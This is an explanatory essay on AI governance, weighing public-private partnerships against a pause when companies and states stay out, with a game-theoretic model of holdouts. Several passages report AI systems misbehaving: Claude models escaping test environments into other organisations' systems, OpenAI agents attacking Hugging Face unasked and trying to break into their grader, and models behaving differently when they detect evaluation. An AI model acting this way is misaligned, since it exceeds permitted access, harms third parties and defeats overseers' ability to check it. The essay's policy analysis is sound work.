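# Can public-private partnership govern the adoption of AI when some companies and states stay out?

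## What the question means and who would have to take part

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on how companies should control and audit their most capable AI models. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos joined the signatories at a White House lunch, but neither company signed. No company from outside the United States signed either. Three days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) described the accord as a matter for six American firms.

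The Accord is a recent and rather thin example of a public-private partnership, an arrangement in which government and companies jointly set, run or check rules. Broadcasting, advertising and banking have had such arrangements for decades. The case for them in AI starts with the fact that governments have the authority to make rules, but companies have the machines and the people who understand them. Industry built nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*.

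A holdout is a company or state that does not join the partnership. Whether a partnership can govern AI despite holdouts, and whether a pause in development would work better, depends on the kind of rule the partners make, the activity it covers, who stays out, and what counts as success.

### Who writes the rule, who checks it, and what happens to those who refuse

A British government paper, *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, divides regulation into setting standards, monitoring and enforcing. Questions about these tasks help distinguish four terms that people often use loosely.

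| Form | Who writes the rule? | Who checks it? | What happens to a company that refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies | Companies, or auditors they hire | Nothing in law, though it may lose reputation or customers |
| Co-regulation | Industry and a public authority | Usually an industry body, with a regulator behind it | A law applies to it anyway |
| Ordinary regulation | A legislature, government or regulator | A public authority | It faces penalties or cannot sell |
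| Public-private partnership | Often both sides | Often both sides | That depends on whether a law stands behind the arrangement |

The first three rows follow the scheme in *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, with one change to the definition of co-regulation. Ofcom says that in co-regulation the authorities "typically" hold backstop powers, meaning legal powers they keep in reserve. A reserve power that covers only members does not reach a company that never joined, so co-regulation here means rules worked out with industry and backed by a law that applies even to those who do not sign. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, is an example. In finance, some countries go further and make membership of an industry scheme a condition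 of the operating licence, as the OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) describes.

Public-private partnership is the broadest term and overlaps with the others, as the Accord shows. White House officials helped shape its text, but the companies' own teams, outside auditors and the companies' board committees check compliance. The Accord imposes no penalty on Microsoft or Amazon. On two of the three questions it is self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also calls it that.

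Real schemes rarely fit in one row. Ofcom treats the forms as a continuum, and its research found that most self-regulatory schemes arose at least partly because companies feared a statute. Companies may therefore follow a voluntary text because they fear a law that has not yet been passed, and they may stop if the threat fades. The Accord mentions possible future laws, but the threat is weak. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

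Which form of regulation suits a problem depends mostly on how far private and public interests coincide. Ofcom argued, in a note reprinted in the UK Parliament Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013), that self-regulation needs the two to be strongly aligned. Co-regulation copes somewhat better with conflict, because the body behind it can impose a sanction if the industry fails to solve its own problems. Ofcom expected statute to work best where commercial and public interests clearly diverge. AI companies share some interests with the public but not others. No developer wants its product to break into a customer's computers, but a developer may well want to release a model before a rival does.

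### Training, releasing and using a model

A framework can govern three stages. In training, a developer runs an enormous computation that produces the model. At release, the developer makes it available to others as a service or as a file. In use, a hospital, bank, school or government agency applies it to its own work.

Ordinary regulation already covers a good deal of AI use. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices containing AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six AI governance arrangements. A device maker cannot stay out, because it needs authorisation to sell, and the FDA can later order a recall or withdraw permission. Courts have improvised looser controls. When a defendant challenged COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates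 the chance of reoffending, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges continue to consult it but barred them from treating its score as decisive. The court could not examine the program's method, which the vendor kept as a trade secret.

Release is more lightly governed. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that seventeen months earlier Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI, which set requirements for developers. Rost regards companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems, and so includes them in the comparison despite their weak design.

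"Adopting AI" means releasing and using it, but both depend on how it was trained. A hospital can try a model on its own records and reject it if the answers are poor, but it has no practical way to inspect how the developer trained it, and a hidden flaw from training reaches every customer at once. Some harm also occurs before any customer is involved, so a rule for hospitals or banks would not prevent it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

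The same division complicates the comparison with a pause, which would halt the training of more capable AI. A pause would not stop a bank from misusing a model it already has, and a rule on lending decisions would not affect the next training run. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about partnerships and still disagree about partnership, because one thinks the main danger is biased or careless use and the other thinks it is future systems.

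### Who would have to join, and why they might

The private sector is made up of companies whose incentives differ a great deal. The NYU Center lists the idea that it is a single partner as one of the false premises of current AI governance.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have the most to give up. Audits cost money and expose secrets, and a developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not. In return, developers hope to gain trust. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the Accord's purpose was to assure the public and customers that the technology works as intended (*Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, The Hitavada, 2026). Developers also want to influence later law. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws. *MARKUP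 Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses this proposal. A developer that expects to face those laws anyway has reason to want its rivals to face them too.

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. A rule that members must watch for misuse and withdraw faulty models is therefore almost impossible for these developers to follow, while for a company that sells access over the internet it is only a nuisance. An open-weight developer could still submit to tests before release, and might gain cautious corporate buyers by doing so, but it has little reason to join a framework written around monitored services.

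Chip and cloud suppliers' membership matters because training takes a lot of hardware, and a developer outside the agreement still has to get it from somewhere. These suppliers sell to careful and careless developers alike, so a rule limiting whom they may supply costs them sales, while an agreement about audits costs them little. The Accord includes Nvidia, one of the main chip suppliers, but not Microsoft or Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers.

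Organisations that use AI mostly want to know what they are buying. The OECD found that certification marks can help customers identify companies that meet a standard, which would be useful to a hospital trust or school district without AI specialists. For these organisations, joining means paperwork, delay and sometimes giving up a cheaper product. They also have some power over sellers, because if enough of them buy only from member companies, membership brings an advantage that holdouts do not receive.

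Governments gain expertise and speed from partnership, and can shift part of the cost of monitoring to business. The legal scholar Elena Chachko, who has studied security cooperation between governments and online platforms, finds in *Public-Private AI Governance Partnerships* that companies can spot trouble in their own products sooner than officials can, while officials have intelligence that companies lack. But much of the cooperation was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it was fair to the users it affected. The OECD adds that partners may weaken a rule to get companies to accept it, and that an overseer can grow too close to those it oversees. A government may also fear that restraining its own companies will give a rival state an advantage, which is a reason to stay out of even those rules it would like everyone to follow.

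### Three ways of not taking part

A company can refuse to sign, or sign and then not comply. Other actors are beyond the rule-maker's reach, such as a foreign developer with no local business or an unknown person running a downloaded model. *The role of self-regulation*, from the magazine edie, counts both refusal and feigned compliance as free-riding. The OECD uses the term only for companies that stay outside a scheme and enjoy its benefits, while Ofcom's test for free-riding covers only members who cheat. A free rider, in the broader sense, is an actor that benefits from others' restraint without bearing its share of the burden.

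Not every holdout fits that description. Microsoft has started its own AI transparency initiative with more than 40 organisations, including Accenture, Mastercard and Volvo Cars. Ofcom found a similar case in British video on demand, where some companies had not joined the industry body but had other arrangements. Counting missing signatures would overstate the gap in both cases, though a transparency initiative does not replace the outside audits that the Accord calls for.

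The remedies also differ. A company that refuses to join may change its mind if membership brings customers, or a law may require it to take part. A partnership needs inspections and some penalty to deal with a member that cheats, and recruiting more members will not help. None of these remedies works on an actor outside the rule-maker's jurisdiction. The rule-maker then has to control something the actor needs, such as chips or access to a market, or reach an agreement with the government that has jurisdiction.

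The damage one absentee does depends on the type of harm. If nine banks out of ten check their lending models for bias, the customers of those nine are better off whatever the tenth does. But nine careful developers offer little protection against an engineered pathogen if the tenth will help anybody make one. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful actor sets the level of protection for everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the extreme position. It credits the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping down the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing and North Korea did so after leaving. It then compares a non-signatory building even one artificial superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that premise, a record like the nuclear treaty's would count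 as failure. However, the premise depends on how dangerous the technology is, so it applies much less to a hospital's scanner or a bank's credit model.

### Four tests of whether a partnership works

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that members carry out. The number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage, because a few companies may do nearly all frontier training while thousands of organisations use the results. Ofcom wanted schemes to include "a very high proportion of traders" or those serving the vast majority of consumers. Industry respondents objected that successful schemes often start small. Ofcom accepted this, but asked whether enough companies would join in time to deal with the problem. That condition is hard to meet in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

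The next test is whether members do what they promised. With AI, even an honest member may not know whether it has. Rost cites evidence that recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, so a company can run every evaluation it agreed to and still be wrong about how its model behaves.

Another question is whether joining changes what members do. Careful companies may be the most willing to sign, and they would look better than non-members even if the agreement had no effect. Collections of success stories cannot rule out this selection effect, a difference that existed before anyone joined. The OECD drew on 23 case studies, but acknowledges that they leave out areas where self-regulation failed and that nobody had independently evaluated most of them. The case studies are useful for seeing how schemes operate, but they are weak evidence that schemes work.

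The last test is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity from members to holdouts. If a member refuses a dangerous request, the customer may turn to an open-weight model. Leakage is hard to measure because the activity moves to the actors who report least.

An invented example shows how widely the four results can differ. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, and a partnership requires an outside safety test before each release. Members account for 80 of the releases and test 72 of them, but they would have tested 40 of those without any agreement. Meanwhile, holdouts release eight extra untested models for customers who do not want to wait. The partnership can report 80 percent coverage and 90 percent compliance, but it has added only 32 tests and has also led to the eight extra untested models.

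## The arguments for negotiated rules and for a pause

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Yet every company and every country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

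The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can support that request because it does not commit them to using those tools. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

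Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a response to the statement, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up capabilities or create severe risks. It favours preparing anyway, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

By the autumn, people were arguing about whether to use the option, and how.

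### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, so capabilities could outrun the work of making them safe.
2. Recent incidents show that current models can already misbehave in ways that would be catastrophic in stronger ones.
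3. An extra year or two, spent studying and improving models like today's, would greatly reduce the risk.
4. One company cannot slow the whole field, and stopping it altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.
5. Companies and governments should therefore agree to slow down, and let outsiders check that they do.

The main incident Amodei has in mind was in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

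His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

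In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block those that pose an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models.

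The argument depends most on its third premise. Amodei explains why time is more useful now than in 2023, when people first proposed a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. This explains why a year of research would be more productive than it used to be, but not how many such years the problem needs.

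The 60-to-90-day waiting period is the only measure with a number attached, and by one estimate it would supply only a few months towards the goal of a year or two. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. An agency could lengthen the period, and the fifth principle might add further delay.

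Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The first reason is a good one against a pause by democracies alone, but it is much weaker against a halt that China also observes and that both sides can verify. The second counts against any delay, including his own, though more strongly against a long halt. So Amodei and those who want a pause disagree mainly about the third, which is a technical question. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the answer without arguing for it.

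To influence companies that won't join, Amodei relies partly on law and partly on what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Staff are thus an exclusive benefit, one that only companies with good practices receive. Amodei is describing his own firm's hiring and gives no data, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. The mechanism also depends on companies competing for the same people, so it can put little pressure on a developer in another country that recruits from a different pool.

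A similar difficulty applies to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the state can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's September proposal included the evaluators but no such penalties. The November principles include a power to block models, which would largely meet this objection if Congress enacted it. Until then, the plan is mostly self-regulation.

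### Whether a few companies would write the rules for everyone

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor in AI, objected to the plan. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote his complaint that a handful of powerful labs in one country would agree on standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He thought this would concentrate power further, and he particularly disliked that the companies might do it under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for such a waiver a ruse.

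Gomez has a commercial interest here, but that doesn't make him wrong. A common limit on the pace of development tends to preserve the existing ranking of companies, because a company in fifth place cannot catch up by working faster. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that frontier developers could do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Protecting that advantage is a sensible way to recruit those developers, but it is also more or less what an outsider would fear.

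OpenAI's Sam Altman has answered part of the objection, though he was not addressing Gomez. He said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That answers the concern about the exemption, but not the question of who decides the limits. Amodei's November principles answer more of the objection, because a legislature would write the main rules. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that American states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Such a law would be harder for incumbents to control than a private agreement, but it would not resolve Gomez's point about one country.

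Critics have questioned who should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that the executive calling for restraint runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to earlier proposals by Amodei, recommends a United Nations process that gives a central place to the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that is independent of both companies and national governments. Either body would have a better claim to speak for the people affected, but neither controls the chips or has authority over the developers. Both would therefore need governments to enforce their decisions, including governments that had refused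 to take part.

A pause would not remove the incumbents' advantage either. If developers could keep selling their existing models but nobody could train better ones, today's leaders might stay ahead until the pause ended.

### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project shares the worry about AI that builds AI but recommends a different policy. Lifland's version aims to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Reaching that confidence will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably cannot gain enough time alone and needs an international agreement. The country should therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain some time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to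 negotiate.

If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. He would also try to slow China down. He supports much of what Amodei wants from Congress, including risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. The two sides could support many of the same bills in the coming year.

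The lead also matters for Amodei's plan, because a country that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, however much it slows, unless its slowdown also slows its rival. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Chinese developers catch up after twelve months. By then the Americans have made six months of normal progress, so the slowdown has delayed the frontier by six months. If the Americans drop to a quarter of normal speed instead, the Chinese developers catch up after eight months, and the delay is still six months.

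In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as "not far behind" on model intelligence. It says that a shortage of computing power holds them back, but that loopholes in American export controls have helped them stay close. On these estimates, even Amodei's year or two is longer than the American lead, so he would need to extend the lead or obtain China's cooperation. This explains why he backs the three bills to tighten chip controls that Mowshowitz lists in his summary.

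AI Futures Project's earlier post, *How to pace the US frontier*, argues that pacing AI development in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible to the extent that they copy the leader, but the gap could still close because they can copy everything the leader has already done.

Lifland's least certain premise is that a pause would impress China. A pause would be more believable than a speech because the United States would be giving something up. But it would also use up some of the lead that makes the United States worth bargaining with, and Chinese negotiators might see no hurry to sign while they were catching up. An analysis from Fudan University offers a little evidence of how Chinese experts see the matter. Discussing Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause, it stresses that laboratories in several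 countries, including both the United States and China, would have to suspend work at the same time, subject to effective verification. It also treats Anthropic's initiative as part of a broader strategy that includes defence work and policy advocacy. A halt ordered by the American government would be harder to read as corporate positioning, but this one analysis does not show how Beijing would respond.

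Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible "in theory" but that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was highly unrealistic in the current state of the world. Her objection applies to both Amodei's third step and Lifland's deal.

### What a treaty and a ban would do

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that shows what a negotiated halt might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would set limits on training runs according to the number of arithmetic operations they use:

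- above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would prohibit new training
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring
- below 10²², it could train freely

The upper limit on training is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. By the paper's estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, and many models near the frontier in 2025 were also somewhat above it. People could keep using existing AI for safe purposes.

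To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate the specialised chips that training requires, track new ones as they leave the factories, and put every large group of chips in a monitored facility. A group counts as large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would let developers make stronger models within the limits.

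The treaty's proponents acknowledge that under it the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some routes to authoritarian abuse would open. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They argue that the treaty is justified because superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, is so dangerous. They regard a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable and think many experts put the risk around that level. Someone who puts it at one in a million would find the treaty's drawbacks far out of proportion to the danger.

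In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The magazine objects, as its headline indicates, that the bill would cover existing AI. Drafters can't easily avoid this problem, because a ban that applied only once superintelligence appeared would come too late, while one based on early signs will cover some ordinary products. An American statute would bind domestic holdouts but not developers in China, so the six-month estimate would apply unless other countries passed similar laws.

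### Adapting institutions

Some people who take AI seriously do not think the speed of its development is the main thing to control. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit how quickly AI has its effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore conclude that society should reform its institutions and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm, which they call the most neglected defence.

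The title refers to a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles. The executives expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, and the critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing capabilities. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are. In medicine, taking both seriously means recognizing that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, and asking whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe.

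Resilience is attractive when some companies and states stay out, because it is the only one of the proposals that works without their cooperation. A hospital that improves its computer security is safer against every attacker, whichever AI model the attacker uses and whether or not the model's developer has signed an agreement.

The argument is strongest where harm depends on slow-moving organisations adopting AI. A bank takes a long time to replace its lending staff, and regulators can watch it happen. Attackers do not need a slow-moving organisation to adopt their tools. Hugging Face, for example, did not adopt the agents that attacked it. If AI-assisted attacks improve faster than hospitals can strengthen their defences, the slowness of organisations becomes dangerous.

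A lot therefore depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. This is evidence against imminent runaway self-improvement, but newer models could overturn it, so the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly.

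They also accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they object to making preservation of the status quo a goal in itself. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that societies nevertheless absorbed. Governments eventually regulated both in detail, so calling AI normal is not an argument for leaving it unregulated.

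### No slowdown

President Trump rejects the whole discussion. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports. *"역겨운 음모, 中만 반겨"⋯트럼프, AI 속도조절론에 발끈* (정, 2026) reports more of his reasoning. He argues that whoever wins the AI race wins overall, that the United States is ahead, and that rapid growth in AI and data centres reflects its lead. He also argues that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power to deal with AI companies that break the law. On this view, slowing down would give away an advantage and gain nothing.

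The conclusion depends more on the claim that the danger is imaginary than on the better-known claim about China. If advanced AI carries a serious risk of escaping human control, developing it first does not amount to winning. Trump offered little argument beyond ridicule that the danger is imaginary, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed that there was too much alarm. Huang has an interest in speed because his company sells the chips, and technology shares slipped that morning as investors considered whether a slowdown would reduce demand for them. The executives who warn of the danger also have an interest in speed, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. These executives may be sincerely worried, but Gomez would answer that the rules would not ruin them.

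Trump treats the American lead as a reason to keep going, while Amodei, in Mowshowitz's summary, treats it as the margin that allows reasonable precautions. Both views are defensible, so even the lead does not clearly favour Trump's conclusion. The United States could slow down only a little without losing a six-month lead.

If governments applied Trump's argument consistently, a single powerful holdout would rule out any restraint that slows AI adoption. The argument is weak against rules that barely slow it, such as asking a hospital to test a diagnostic tool before using it. His administration has not been completely opposed to restraint. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and the voluntary Accord followed two weeks after his posts. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but companies cannot plan around such a guardrail,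 and it lasts only until the next election.

### Whether holdouts are a bigger problem for a pause

Some companies and states may stay out of a pause, just as they may stay out of a partnership, but the two differ in how much a holdout gains and how easily others can catch it.

| Rule | What a company gains by breaking it | What an inspector must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Lower costs and a short head start | Whether the tests were good enough |
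| A waiting period before using a new model for research | Faster research while rivals wait | What staff do with the model inside the company |
| A halt to large training runs | A lead that grows while everyone else stands still | Whether large groups of chips are training a new model |

A company gains more by cheating on a pause than by breaking negotiated rules. One that skips a test may reach customers a few weeks early, while one that secretly continues training could end up with the only advanced model in the world. The damage to everyone else is also larger, because a pause exists to prevent anyone from building that model. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that even a joint American and Chinese pause would fail in perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, because the next developer would catch up. Amodei likewise ranks a full pause as the hardest of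 the international agreements he considers.

A halt is the easiest option to verify, at least for large training runs. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies make them. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without deciding whether a model is safe. Enforcing a safety standard requires that judgement, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Lifland thinks the current science of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls about blocking models unavoidable, which is one reason he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Speed limits fall awkwardly in between, since an inspector has to know what happens inside a company day by day. Embedded evaluators might manage that in San Francisco, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese government admitting American evaluators, or the American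 government admitting Chinese ones.

But enforcing the draft treaty requires more than counting chips. The same chips can run an existing model or train a new one, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell the difference. The ban on some kinds of research would be even harder to enforce, because an idea for a better algorithm can be written down in a notebook. And if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips, inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips, while the reward for cheating would stay just as large.

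Catching a violator also achieves nothing unless somebody is prepared to act. The 2025 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. Against states that never join, it relies first on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It would reward members with security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions where rewards were not enough. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal for an international limit on computing power, would similarly deny non-signatories the best hardware and give signatories technical help.

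A partnership would use these tools to attract reluctant members. Even if a few stay out, it can still improve the behaviour of those who join. A pause needs nearly all developers capable of frontier training to take part, but there are few of them, and even fewer suppliers make the chips they depend on. That could make a pause easier or harder to maintain, depending on whether the governments that control the chips would keep cutting off a holdout when doing so became expensive.

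## What formal models predict when some actors stay out

Isolating a company or state that stays out costs money, and so does holding back while others profit from that restraint. Economists study such situations with formal models, in which they assign gains and losses to each actor and work out what everyone would do if they all followed their own interests. The models can show which conditions an arrangement needs to keep working when some actors refuse to join, but they can't forecast what a particular company will do.

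Most of this work goes back to Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that people with a common interest may not act on it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that political theorists had tended to assume they would. Olson pointed out that a contributor bears the whole burden of its contribution, while the benefit spreads over the group. In a large group, each member's share of the benefit from its own contribution may be negligible, so it does best by letting the others contribute. If all members reason this way, nobody contributes, even though they would all have gained if everyone had contributed.

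AI safety partly fits this description. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect markets to supply too little of it, because a company pays for its own precautions but receives only some of the benefits. But some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives a company a selfish reason to do it and its government a reason not to share the results with rivals.

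Olson's logic allows for collective action in two cases. A subgroup may gain enough to go ahead even if everyone else free-rides, or contributing may be tied to something people want for themselves. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, offers its members outings, and early trade unions offered cheap insurance. Olson called such rewards selective incentives, and in a partnership they are the benefits reserved for members. They work only while outsiders can't get the same thing elsewhere. Unions lost some of their appeal when employers began to provide insurance.

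Small groups organise more easily than large ones. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics describes the typical result as the "exploitation of the great by the small". Six AI companies can organise far more easily than the billions of people their products affect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants frontier developers to reach an agreement, but it is also why Gomez's worry about a cartel deserves attention.

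### Four members out of ten

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) uses a mathematically simple model to study how many countries would join a treaty if nobody could force them to. The model also applies to companies if no court or regulator can compel them to join.

Suppose each of ten actors can make an effort, such as holding back a risky product. An actor that makes the effort loses 3.5 and gives every one of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. An actor on its own would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. If all ten made the effort, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, or 65 in total.

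Some of them could sign an agreement and decide together what its members will do. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from making the effort, so they would not make it. Four members would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they would go ahead. The six outsiders would then get 4 each without making any effort, and all ten actors together would get 26.

The stable number of members is four. If a member leaves, the remaining three stop making the effort, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5. If an outsider joins, it gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 instead of the 4 it gets by staying out. The agreement therefore survives six holdouts, but it achieves only 40 percent of what full cooperation would.

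The holdouts also do eight times as well as the members, so every actor would prefer to hold out. The model does not determine which four will join, but Barrett shows that if the actors choose in turn, the early ones refuse and the last four have to join. A company that announces early and firmly that it won't take part may therefore have a sound strategy.

In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of the effort divided by the benefit it gives each actor. Changing the cost in the example has an odd effect:

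| Cost of the effort | Stable number of members | Total achieved | Total if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

In Barrett's model, agreements attract the most members when there is least to gain from cooperating. If an agreement requires little effort, two members will keep to it whatever the others do, so the others can safely stay out. If it requires a lot, an agreement among nine members collapses as soon as one leaves, so all nine stay. Barrett concludes that voluntary treaties work worst when the world needs them most. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is succeeding.

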